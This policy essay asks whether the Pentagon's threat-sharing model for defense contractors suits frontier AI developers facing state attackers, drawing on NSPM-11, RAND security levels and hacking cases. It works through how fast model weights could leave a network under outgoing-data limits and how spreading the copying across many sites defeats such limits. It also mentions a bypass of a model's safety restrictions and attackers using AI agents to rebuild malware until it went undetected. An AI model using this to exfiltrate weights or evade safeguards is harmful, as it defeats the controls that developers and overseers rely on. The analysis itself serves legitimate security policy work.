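# Does defense-contractor threat sharing fit frontier AI developers facing state attackers?

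## The contractor model and the proposal to extend it to AI developers

The United States military buys its weapons, spare parts, software and services from private companies, known together as the defense industrial base. They range from prime contractors that assemble aircraft to small subcontractors that machine a single fitting. These companies keep military information on their own networks, and foreign governments' hackers break in to get it. Under the contractor model, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, share threat information and security services with the contractors, who report intrusions in return.

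In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on artificial intelligence in the national security agencies. It directs those agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, which may include technical support like that given to defense contractors. The companies are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like defense contractors, they have reason to fear state attackers, meaning a government's own hackers and spies and anyone working on its behalf. Whether an arrangement made for defense contractors would protect AI developers depends a good deal on how it works in practice.

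### One intrusion, step by step

A hypothetical firm of eighty people makes fin actuators for a missile, using drawings from the prime contractor. The drawings are unclassified, but the Pentagon restricts who may see them. Military information of this kind, which a contractor holds under a Pentagon contract and must protect, is called covered defense information. One day the firm's network administrator notices that an engineer's computer has been sending data at night to a web domain that nobody at the firm recognizes.

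The Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), cited as 32 CFR Part 236, sets out what the firm must do next. The firm has 72 hours from discovery, until Friday morning, to file a report on a Pentagon website. Its staff must find out which computers, accounts and files the intruder reached. If they isolate malicious software, they must send it to the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), the Pentagon's center for digital forensics. They must keep copies of the affected machines and the network recordings for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon asks for them. They must also tell the prime contractor.

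At DC3, the report goes to the DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE). Its analysts take the malicious file apart to look for indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that others can search for. Here, they are the domain name, the internet address behind it, and the file's fingerprint, a short string that identifies the file wherever it turns up. The analysts compare these with intelligence from other agencies and with earlier reports, then send the indicators to the program's other members without naming the firm. A maker of radar parts in another state, unaware that it has an intruder, searches its own logs for the domain name and finds that one of its servers contacted that domain three weeks ago.

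The warning worked because the intruder used the same domain twice. A careful attacker can register a new domain within minutes, leaving the old indicator useful only for searching past activity. An attack technique, a method the attacker uses repeatedly, is harder to change. For example, an attacker might steal a maintenance vendor's password and then use only the administrative tools already on the victim's machines, so that no malicious file appears. DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* lists products of both kinds. Members get a weekly roundup of indicators they can load directly into their defensive software, and longer reports on how particular hacking groups operate and which technologies they pursue.

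Besides using the firm's report to warn others, the Pentagon, as a customer, wants to know what it has lost, such as the missile drawings. In *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026), DCISE's director, Terry Kalka, explains that senior leaders may have to change what they buy or how they run a mission if sensitive information has leaked. He also says that if ransomware has stopped a munitions supplier, they need to know that deliveries will not come.

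### The reporting duty, the voluntary exchange and the NSA's services

The imagined case combines arrangements that have different legal bases. The contract requires the 72-hour report, and the requirement extends to subcontractors that handle covered defense information. It binds the actuator firm whether or not the firm has joined any threat-sharing program. A contractor must report an incident that affects covered defense information, the systems that hold it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the military has designated as critical, such as airlift. It may choose whether to report other intrusions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the report counts as information created by or for the Pentagon, which may use it for any lawful government purpose. However, officials must protect the company's trade secrets and minimize identifying details when they release anything.

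The warning to the radar company belongs to a separate, voluntary program, which ExecutiveGov dates to 2008. The Pentagon issued the current rule in 2015 and revised the entry requirements in 2024. A contractor that handles covered defense information may sign a standard contract, the Framework Agreement, under which it and the government exchange threat information. Members need permission to share what they receive outside the company. They need not act on a warning, and either side can leave at any time. Some of the material is classified. To receive it electronically, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that it may hold classified information.

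DCISE now has more than 1,300 member companies, according to its director, Terry Kalka, in *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*. He counts 1,260 threat products and 131,000 indicators for the 2025 fiscal year, and says 95 percent of the threat data is not commercially available. Sharing is anonymous unless the company waives anonymity, which Kalka says has built trust among members, some of which compete for the same contracts. Members and DCISE still exchange most information by encrypted email, with a telephone call in an emergency, while DCISE develops an automated feed. Another service, already automated, reads logs from more than 350 contractor firewalls, scores the activity they record against government and public data, and blocks about 46,000 threats a month.

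The NSA's offer is separate again. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four services, free to any company with an active Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information:

- Protective DNS checks each web domain that a company's computers try to reach and refuses the ones known to be malicious.
- Attack surface management scans the company's internet-facing systems the way an outside attacker would and sends back a ranked list of things to fix.
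- An automated penetration test, meant for small businesses, tries to break through the company's internal network and retests after each repair.
- Threat intelligence collaboration opens a secure channel between the company's analysts and the NSA's.

These services draw partly on the NSA's interception of foreign communications, which no private security firm can match. Enrolling does not oblige a contractor to report incidents to the NSA's collaboration center, but its contract still requires it to report them to the Pentagon.

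It is difficult to tell how much all this protects contractors because the published figures mostly count output. A blocked connection isn't necessarily a prevented theft, and neither Kalka's slides nor the NSA's page compares members with similar companies that stayed out. In 2025, outside researchers who hunt for flaws in contractors' public systems prompted 128 repairs, which Kalka credits with saving about $1.3 billion. That figure is 128 times $10.22 million, the average cost of a data breach, so it assumes that every flaw would otherwise have led to an average breach. The NSA's statement that its intelligence sharing has exposed and remediated active state intrusion attempts across hundreds of customers is better evidence that the method can work, though the agency doesn't say how many attempts. The contractor model seems to do some good for contractors, but these sources don't show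 how much.

### What an AI developer has to lose

A frontier AI developer's most obvious valuables are its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) compared reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with the cost of running such a model, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models are old now, but nearly all the expense still comes before a theft.

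Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. These are kept in code, in documents and in people's heads. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but with these methods and enough computing power the thief can train the next one. A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, by running a distillation campaign in which it queries the model on a large scale and trains its own model on the answers.

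RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out what it would take to protect model weights from different kinds of attackers. They identified 38 ways to steal the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and found that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. They then set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

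| RAND security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year |
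| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority |

An insider is anyone who misuses authorized access or is forced to, including employees, contractors and vendors' staff. SL4 is the first level that addresses state attackers in the full sense. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 the researchers judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed most about the upper two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

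The scale can be roughly compared with the Pentagon's requirements for its own suppliers. RAND's list for SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting controlled information on contractors' systems, and the top tier of the Pentagon's newer certification scheme. A contractor in full compliance would therefore have only part of what RAND recommends against criminals and insiders, and would still need to add the measures against ordinary state operations. RAND also confined its study to weights, partly because a model's architecture, the structure that exists before training, is harder to protect. More people need to know the architecture, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A high security level therefore does not show that a developer's algorithmic secrets are safe.

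### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

The proposal to extend the contractor model takes up one paragraph of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the full text of NSPM-11. Section 4(c) gives four officials 120 days from June 5, 2026, that is until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that will help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks". The four are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA. The partnerships may include

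- sharing threat intelligence,
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses,
- help with vetting personnel,
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone,
- better physical and cyber security for data centers, and
- technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners".

The officials *shall* develop partnerships, but those partnerships *may* include the listed forms of help, so an agency could comply by holding a single joint exercise and sharing no threat information. Read literally, the comparison with contractors applies only to the last item. The memorandum doesn't define "technical support", which might mean malware analysis like DC3's, the NSA's filtering and scanning, or both. Personnel vetting and the physical protection of data centers go beyond DCISE's program and the NSA's four services.

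The list still covers most of what the contractor model provides, but it leaves out the model's obligations. Section 4(c) does not require an AI developer to report an intrusion, whereas the actuator firm had to meet its Friday deadline. An AI version would start with the voluntary exchange and the services, and would depend on developers' goodwill for the incident reports that make up part of the exchange's material.

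The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents the partnerships as an offer, but Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, sees them more as part of a bargain. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he describes threat sharing as one of the incentives the government uses to try to influence the firms that build frontier models, since it cannot build them itself, while the memorandum's provision for ending contracts is the penalty.

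The work runs through the NSA's AI Security Center, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center after the administration's preferred name for AI. This makes practical sense because the center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also works with defense contractors. Its stated mission fits less well. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes that mission as promoting secure AI within national security systems and the defense industrial base. A developer's training cluster for a commercial model belongs to neither, although the same page also mentions the broader aim of defending the nation's AI in collaboration with industry.

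### What has followed in public

By December 6, 2026, nine weeks after the deadline, no agency or company appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c). Officials have discussed related subjects. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, mentioned "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially with frontier model companies. He named no company and was discussing access to models, chiefly under a separate executive order that lets developers volunteer powerful models for government testing before release. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

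Two days before the deadline, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that AI companies must secure themselves against China, whose developers he described as relying heavily on distillation. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports much praise for collaboration with industry but does not mention a program under section 4(c). The day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). On October 20, the NSA and other agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent (NSA, 2026). This guidance is for any organization that uses AI and does not address foreign theft.

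This silence is weak evidence that nothing exists. Section 5(e) of the same memorandum calls for a strategy on AI risk that is expected to be published, while section 4(c) has no such language. The government has also recently kept much of its contact with developers private. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working out secret safety measures with AI companies. In December, VandeHei (2026) revealed in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it. The NSA and the largest developers therefore have an open channel,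 but whether it carries anything like DCISE's indicators is not public.

### The argument from analogy

With no program on view, the case for section 4(c) has to rest on its reasoning. The contractor model helps contractors; frontier AI developers resemble contractors in the ways that make it help; so something like it should help them too. The resemblance has several parts, and each corresponds to a point at which the story of the actuator firm could have gone wrong. They can also fail separately. If attacks on AI developers leave nothing that others can search for, even a developer eager to join gains little from the warnings. If the terms of entry are unacceptable, good warnings go unread. Written out, the premises are these:

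1. **Similar assets.** What AI developers hold is enough like covered defense information that measures for protecting the one also protect the other, and the government has a comparable stake in its loss.
2. **Similar attackers.** The state attackers that rob defense contractors also go after AI developers, so that what the government learns from one group of victims, or from spying on the attackers, is useful to the other.
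3. **Shareable traces.** Theft from an AI developer, whether by hackers, by insiders or through distillation, leaves indicators or reveals attack techniques that another company can look for in time to matter.
4. **Staff who can receive warnings.** Developers employ people whom the government may lawfully tell, and those people can act on a warning within a commercial company with an international workforce.
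5. **Acceptable terms of entry.** Developers can meet the conditions for joining, and will think the help worth what the government asks in exchange.

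## What is protected: defense information compared with model weights and algorithmic secrets

All of the actuator firm's obligations arose because its drawings were covered defense information. The first premise of the argument from analogy is that an AI developer's weights and methods are similar enough to those drawings that the same protection suits them, and that the government loses something comparable when someone steals them.

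### What makes a drawing covered defense information

To be protected as defense information under the Code of Federal Regulations, information must meet two conditions. First, it must be unclassified and be either technical information with a military or space application that is subject to controls on access or distribution, or other information in the government's registry of controlled unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to safeguard. Second, either the Pentagon must have supplied it, marked or otherwise identified in an agreement with the contractor, or the contractor must have collected, developed, received, sent, used or stored it in support of the work under that agreement.

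That last branch is broad. If the firm's engineers run a stress analysis of the fin shaft for the contract, their figures can be covered defense information even if no official has seen them. The regulation's examples of technical information include data sets and source code as well as drawings, so a weights file's format would not obviously exclude it. The definition also does not depend on who owns the information.

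The regulation still clearly serves the Pentagon's interest. It describes the voluntary program as a way to safeguard Pentagon information on contractors' networks. After a theft, the Pentagon assesses the effect on defense programs, research projects and warfighting capabilities. It does not count the business the firm may lose to a foreign copy of its actuator.

### Weights and methods as company property

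The law protects a developer's model weights differently, mainly as trade secrets, like the rest of what the developer knows. The developer paid for the training, decides who may use the model, and may publish the weights if it likes, and no government official marks the file. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, lists code, model architectures, training data, optimization methods and deployment strategies among AI companies' trade secrets. The paper is about employees who leave for a competitor. A lawsuit can do some good in that situation but very little against a foreign intelligence service.

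An AI developer decides for itself which of its secrets are sensitive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its study of model weights, leaves that choice to each organization and accepts that some methods are better published. A developer might guard a training method in March and describe it at a conference in June without needing the Pentagon's permission. The actuator firm would need permission to publish the missile drawings. Analysts handling a theft from a contractor can start from an agreement that identifies at least some of the sensitive information, but after a theft from a developer, they would have to ask the developer what the stolen files were.

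According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. The contractor model could help fill that gap whatever the legal status of the weights.

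### Export controls and the dispute over Mythos 5

Export law came closest to giving model weights their own status. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as a summary on JD Supra explains, and required a license to export them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that officials had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change took effect on November 19 and removed 4E091. Model weights therefore no longer have their own export classification.

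Even if 4E091 had been enforced, a commercial model's weights would not have become covered defense information, because the definition also requires a connection with a Pentagon agreement. A license requirement would also have done little against theft, since it restrains an owner who wants to send something abroad, and hackers would steal the weights without seeking a license.

The Commerce Department seemed to go much further on June 12, 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own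 foreign employees in the United States, could access two of the company's AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users at short notice and switched both models off for everyone.

Officials were worried about what foreigners could make the models do through the ordinary service, which requires no copy of the weights. The dispute therefore does not show that Washington had begun to treat weights as a national secret. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that a US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safety restrictions. Anyone who used it could have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown also points out that, if the controlled item was the model itself rather than its weights or source code, this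 was the first time Commerce had treated a model as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote access as an export. Three opinions that the department published from 2009 to 2014 take the opposite view of cloud software, and a bill pending in Congress would grant the power that the letter presupposed.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26, a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. On June 30, a third letter removed the requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Commerce showed that it could restrict one developer's product overnight, though the legal basis was contested. However, none of these published accounts mentions a duty on Anthropic to guard its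 weights or report their loss, which are the duties that matter for the comparison with contractors.

### Size, copies and constant use

A new contract could remove many of the legal differences, but the physical ones are harder to remove. The weights of a frontier model reach terabytes, according to RAND. The drawings for a fin actuator might fill a few hundred megabytes, and a description of a better training method might fit on a page.

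The prime contractor, the actuator firm and perhaps a machine shop or two hold copies of the drawings. The weights of a commercial model are stored in more places. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on concealing weights in the memory of AI chips, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters that the operator controls tightly, while serving customers is spread over rented chips, shared data centers and distant sites, with the same file unchanged through millions of requests. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, infers that Claude's weights are in many data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, based on the cloud regions that offer Claude. This is a fairly natural inference, but it rests on availability.

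A developer also has to keep its weights in use all the time, because it earns money by having them loaded on machines that answer requests from the internet. The actuator firm can lock its drawings away when the production run ends. RAND's strictest security level requires weights to be on a completely isolated network except in production use, which is where most copies of a popular model are.

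Weights are easier to guard than drawings in one respect. A machinist has to read a drawing to cut the part, but RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights file. A developer can therefore put the file behind an interface that returns the model's answers and resists copying.

Researchers can't work with a training method unless they understand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say such methods are on engineers' hard drives, in design documents and collaboration tools, in messages, and in the memories of researchers and executives. They think complete isolation of the methods may be infeasible, whereas RAND's second security level already requires developers to keep every copy of the weights on servers and off laptops.

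### How long it takes to get them out

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A thief can send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same file takes 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days. The table adds a much tighter limit and uses illustrative sizes for the drawings and the page of notes.

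| What leaves the network | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 250 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | About a year |
| Actuator drawings, 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Page on a training method, 3 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.002 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Copying the weights quickly would produce unusual traffic that security systems can block, and copying them slowly would give staff more time to notice. Anthropic called the limits preliminary. They were one of more than 100 security controls that together were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

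Constant use makes such a limit harder to set. A site that sent customers a million tokens a second, or about 750,000 words, would need 36 megabits per second at six characters a word, including spaces. The developer could not set the limit any lower without cutting off customers. A thief who used the whole allowance could take a terabyte in about two and a half days, but customers would get no answers during that time, which would surely prompt an investigation. If the thief used only a spare tenth of the allowance, the theft would take nearly 26 days.

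Additional copies weaken the defense further. If twenty sites hold the same weights and each allows 10 megabits per second, a thief with access to all of them can take a twentieth of the file from each and finish in about 11 hours. The developer would have to monitor all the sites together, including those it rents.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, the two groups may have had different kinds of sites in mind, since a very low limit is workable for a research cluster that sends out little data but not for a busy commercial site.

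No limit on upload speed is low enough to protect the page of notes. At 250 kilobits per second, stealing the weights would take a year, but the page would leave in a tenth of a second, and an employee who has memorized it doesn't need the network at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the lack of a natural "size defense". Participants in their workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The researchers' main recommendation is to compartmentalize the knowledge, dividing it up so that few people hold all of it.

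The drawings are much closer to the page than to the weights in this respect, because a limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte for more than a week would let the drawings out in minutes. None of the NSA's four services for contractors sets such a limit. Its web filter could help AI developers too, since it would block a connection to a known malicious domain whatever the thief was sending. But developers have to build their own limits on outgoing data, the defense that takes the most advantage of the weights' size.

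### What a thief can do with them, and for how long

A thief can use stolen weights almost at once. RAND lists only two other requirements: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute it.

To benefit from a stolen method, a thief needs data, engineers and computing power, or a buyer who has them, but the method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a finished model to run, but could have improved every model they trained later.

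A foreign government could use stolen missile drawings to copy the missile or to find its weaknesses. Copying it also requires the alloys, the machine tools and a good deal of testing, while finding a weakness may require only engineers who can read the drawings.

Weapon drawings keep their value longer than model weights because a missile can stay in service for decades, while AI models become outdated much faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the original computing power. The weights therefore lose their commercial value quickly, though an old model that can write attack code remains useful for that purpose. A secret method keeps its value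 until someone else discovers it or finds a better one, which may take weeks or years.

This affects how a theft report can be used. When the actuator firm reports its loss, the Pentagon can change the design or plan missions around the weakness. A developer that reports stolen weights can help others find the same intruder and tell officials what a foreign government now has. But neither the developer nor the government can alter the stolen copy, so catching a theft in progress matters more.

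### Three hard cases

Defense information and commercial AI are not always separate. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, and allows them to use customized models where a commercial product is unsuitable.

**A model fine-tuned for a classified network.** Suppose a developer fine-tunes its commercial model on an agency's own material. If the material is classified, the agency would presumably treat the resulting weights as classified too. The stricter rules for classified work would then apply instead of those for covered defense information, which is unclassified by definition. If the material is controlled but unclassified and the work falls under a Pentagon agreement, the new weights probably qualify as covered defense information, because the developer produced them for that agreement. Either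 way, the rules protect the customized copy. The general model it came from has most of the abilities a foreign government would want, but it remains in commercial data centers without that protection.

When the military also uses a commercial model, the developer arguably uses the model's weights in support of an agreement, so they may pass the second test. They probably fail the first, because no export classification now covers them and their general usefulness to soldiers does not legally restrict access to them. But if an officer pastes a controlled drawing into the model, the developer's servers may become a covered system. The developer would then have to report an intrusion into those servers to the Pentagon, whether or not the intruder touched the weights. It might not have to report an intrusion into another cluster that holds identical weights.

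The military's interest as an AI customer also differs from its interest in the missile. NSPM-11 calls for contract terms to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly change a model on which troops depend. Copying the weights leaves the military's own model unchanged and working. The harm is that an adversary now has the same tool and can search its private copy for weaknesses.

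**An unreleased model that no agency has bought** is not covered by any agreement, so it involves no covered defense information and the developer, unlike the actuator firm, has no duty to report. Yet the model may be the most valuable thing the developer has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security has not kept up with the abilities of their most advanced internal models. The government's concern is also easiest to understand in this case. Officials can worry about the theft of such work before anyone sells it, as some did over the developers' progress on code-breaking mathematics.

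### Ownership and the government's stake

A defender of the analogy can answer that contractors also own much of what they guard. The actuator firm may have invented a process for hardening the shaft, and that process may be worth more to it than any drawing from the prime contractor. The Code of Federal Regulations has a category for such trade secrets and commercial information, and covered defense information can include material a contractor developed itself.

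The trade-secret category supports this reply less than it seems to, because it restricts what officials may do with secrets a company has already given them. The program protects those secrets from foreign hackers mainly because they are on the same network as the Pentagon's information. That protection is still useful, since defenses that keep an intruder away from the missile drawings also keep the intruder away from the hardening process. The same tools could protect an AI developer's files, whoever owns them.

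The reply is stronger on the government's stake, because a government can have a large stake in a model it has never bought, just as it has one in a privately owned power grid. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 refers to "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" without requiring that the government own them or have a contract for them. *AI Security Priorities* gives a strategic reason for protecting models, since an adversary with stolen weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a public safety concern, which is that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give developers a reason to deploy their models safely.

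A stake of that kind can justify an offer of help, but the contractor's duties come from an agreement. An AI developer would have similar duties only if it accepted them by contract or a new law imposed them.

Weights and algorithmic secrets may also need different kinds of help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for algorithmic secrets, to match RAND's levels for weights. They judge the third to be within the range of what security-conscious defense contractors already maintain. The top two, meant to protect against state attackers, involve isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help. The most useful items in section 4(c) for algorithmic secrets may therefore be personnel vetting and physical security, which lie outside the usual services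 for contractors. The shared warnings and network tools central to the contractor model are more useful for weights, provided that the same attackers target both defense information and weights.

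## Whether the attackers are the same

A warning about an intruder helps only companies that the same intruder may target. The radar company could use the actuator firm's warning because the same group of hackers had broken into both. The analogy's second premise is that AI developers and defense contractors also face the same state attackers.

### How hackers have robbed the defense industry

In March 2011 the security company RSA caught hackers stealing from its network. Employees at many companies, including Lockheed Martin, logged in with RSA's SecurID tokens, small devices that show a constantly changing number. In an open letter, RSA told customers that the attack was extremely sophisticated and that the hackers had taken information about SecurID. RSA was confident that nobody could use the information to attack a customer directly. But it conceded in a customer notice, *Required Actions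 for SecurID Installations*, that hackers might use the information to weaken customers' logins as part of a broader attack.

RSA later explained that the hackers had emailed a few employees a spreadsheet disguised as a recruitment plan. When one of them opened it, the file exploited an unknown flaw in Adobe Flash and installed Poison Ivy, a remote-control program already in wide use. In June, RSA confirmed that hackers had used the stolen information in a failed attack on Lockheed Martin, according to SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011). Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told senators in 2012 that China was behind the theft from RSA. The hackers probably wanted RSA's secrets mainly to reach its customers. RSA's warning gave Lockheed about two months to prepare, though it is hard to tell how much that helped.

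Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, admitted conspiring from October 2008 to March 2014 to hack into U.S. defense contractors' systems with two people in China, whom prosecutors identified as military officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Su told them which people, companies and technologies to target, but did no hacking himself. Once one of them was inside a company's network, he emailed Su lists of the files he could reach, and Su marked the ones to steal. The *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes a list of 1,467 pages that Su cut to 146 files and folders. Su then translated some of the stolen files, and the group wrote reports addressed to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff,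 its intelligence arm. Su hoped to make money from the scheme. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

The size of the theft is uncertain. The Air Force investigators' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* puts it at more than 630,000 Boeing files on the C-17 cargo aircraft. But The Register (2014) traced that number, and a total of 65 gigabytes, to claims by the hackers themselves, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The prosecutors' filing cites one hacker's claim of 85,000 files. Two smaller losses are better documented. The hackers took the flight test plan for the F-35 fighter, on which skilled staff had spent nearly 60,000 hours, and a presentation on the device that ejects missiles from the F-22. Prosecutors could not always tell whose computers a file had come from, because several contractors worked on the same projects.

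The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps American organizations defend their systems, gives a more detailed account of what intruders do inside a contractor's network. CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (October 2022) covers a defense organization that several groups of hackers had probably entered. Investigators never learned how the first group got in. By mid-January 2021 some of the hackers had reached the organization's email server, and within four hours they were searching mailboxes. They also had a stolen administrator account. In February they spent three days collecting files, including contract documents, from shared drives. They packed the files into pieces of about 3 megabytes with WinRAR, an ordinary compression program that they had renamed to disguise it.

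In March, hackers exploited four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant 17 copies of China Chopper, a small program that lets an outsider control a server through a web page. They also used Impacket, a free toolkit, to run commands on other machines. From late July to mid-October, they used a custom program, CovalentStealer, to copy the remaining sensitive files to a Microsoft OneDrive folder. CISA began its response in November, but the intruders kept their access until mid-January 2022, a year after they arrived, probably because they logged in with genuine credentials. CISA calls them advanced persistent threats, a term that usually means state hackers, but does not name a government.

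Defense firms are still targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and links it to the hackers Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did, so a file fingerprint shared by one victim would soon have been useless to the next.

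The kinds of targets that Anthropic lists for this group do not include AI developers. But Anthropic could watch the Russian hackers steal from drone makers because the hackers were using its product. A developer may therefore be able to warn contractors about a state attacker that has never tried to break into the developer itself, which the contractor model doesn't anticipate.

### Attempts on AI developers' staff and software

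The public record for AI developers is much shorter. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that someone had sent malicious emails to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organization. The sender used a free email account, described a problem with an AI tool, and asked for help from technical staff. The attached archive would install SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

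OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had tried to phish its employees at their work and personal email addresses by posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. OpenAI said that the attempts had failed and that its security systems had stopped the messages sent to work accounts.

This is the best public evidence for the premise, because the attackers reused their tools. Cisco researchers had first described SugarGh0st in 2023, in attacks on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry and on people in South Korea. Proofpoint had since seen it in emails to an American telecommunications company, an international media organization and a South Asian government body. A warning from any of those victims might have helped OpenAI. However, none of them was a defense contractor, and Proofpoint could not confidently tie the campaign to a particular state's objectives.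 It is also hard to tell from a handful of emails what the senders would have taken.

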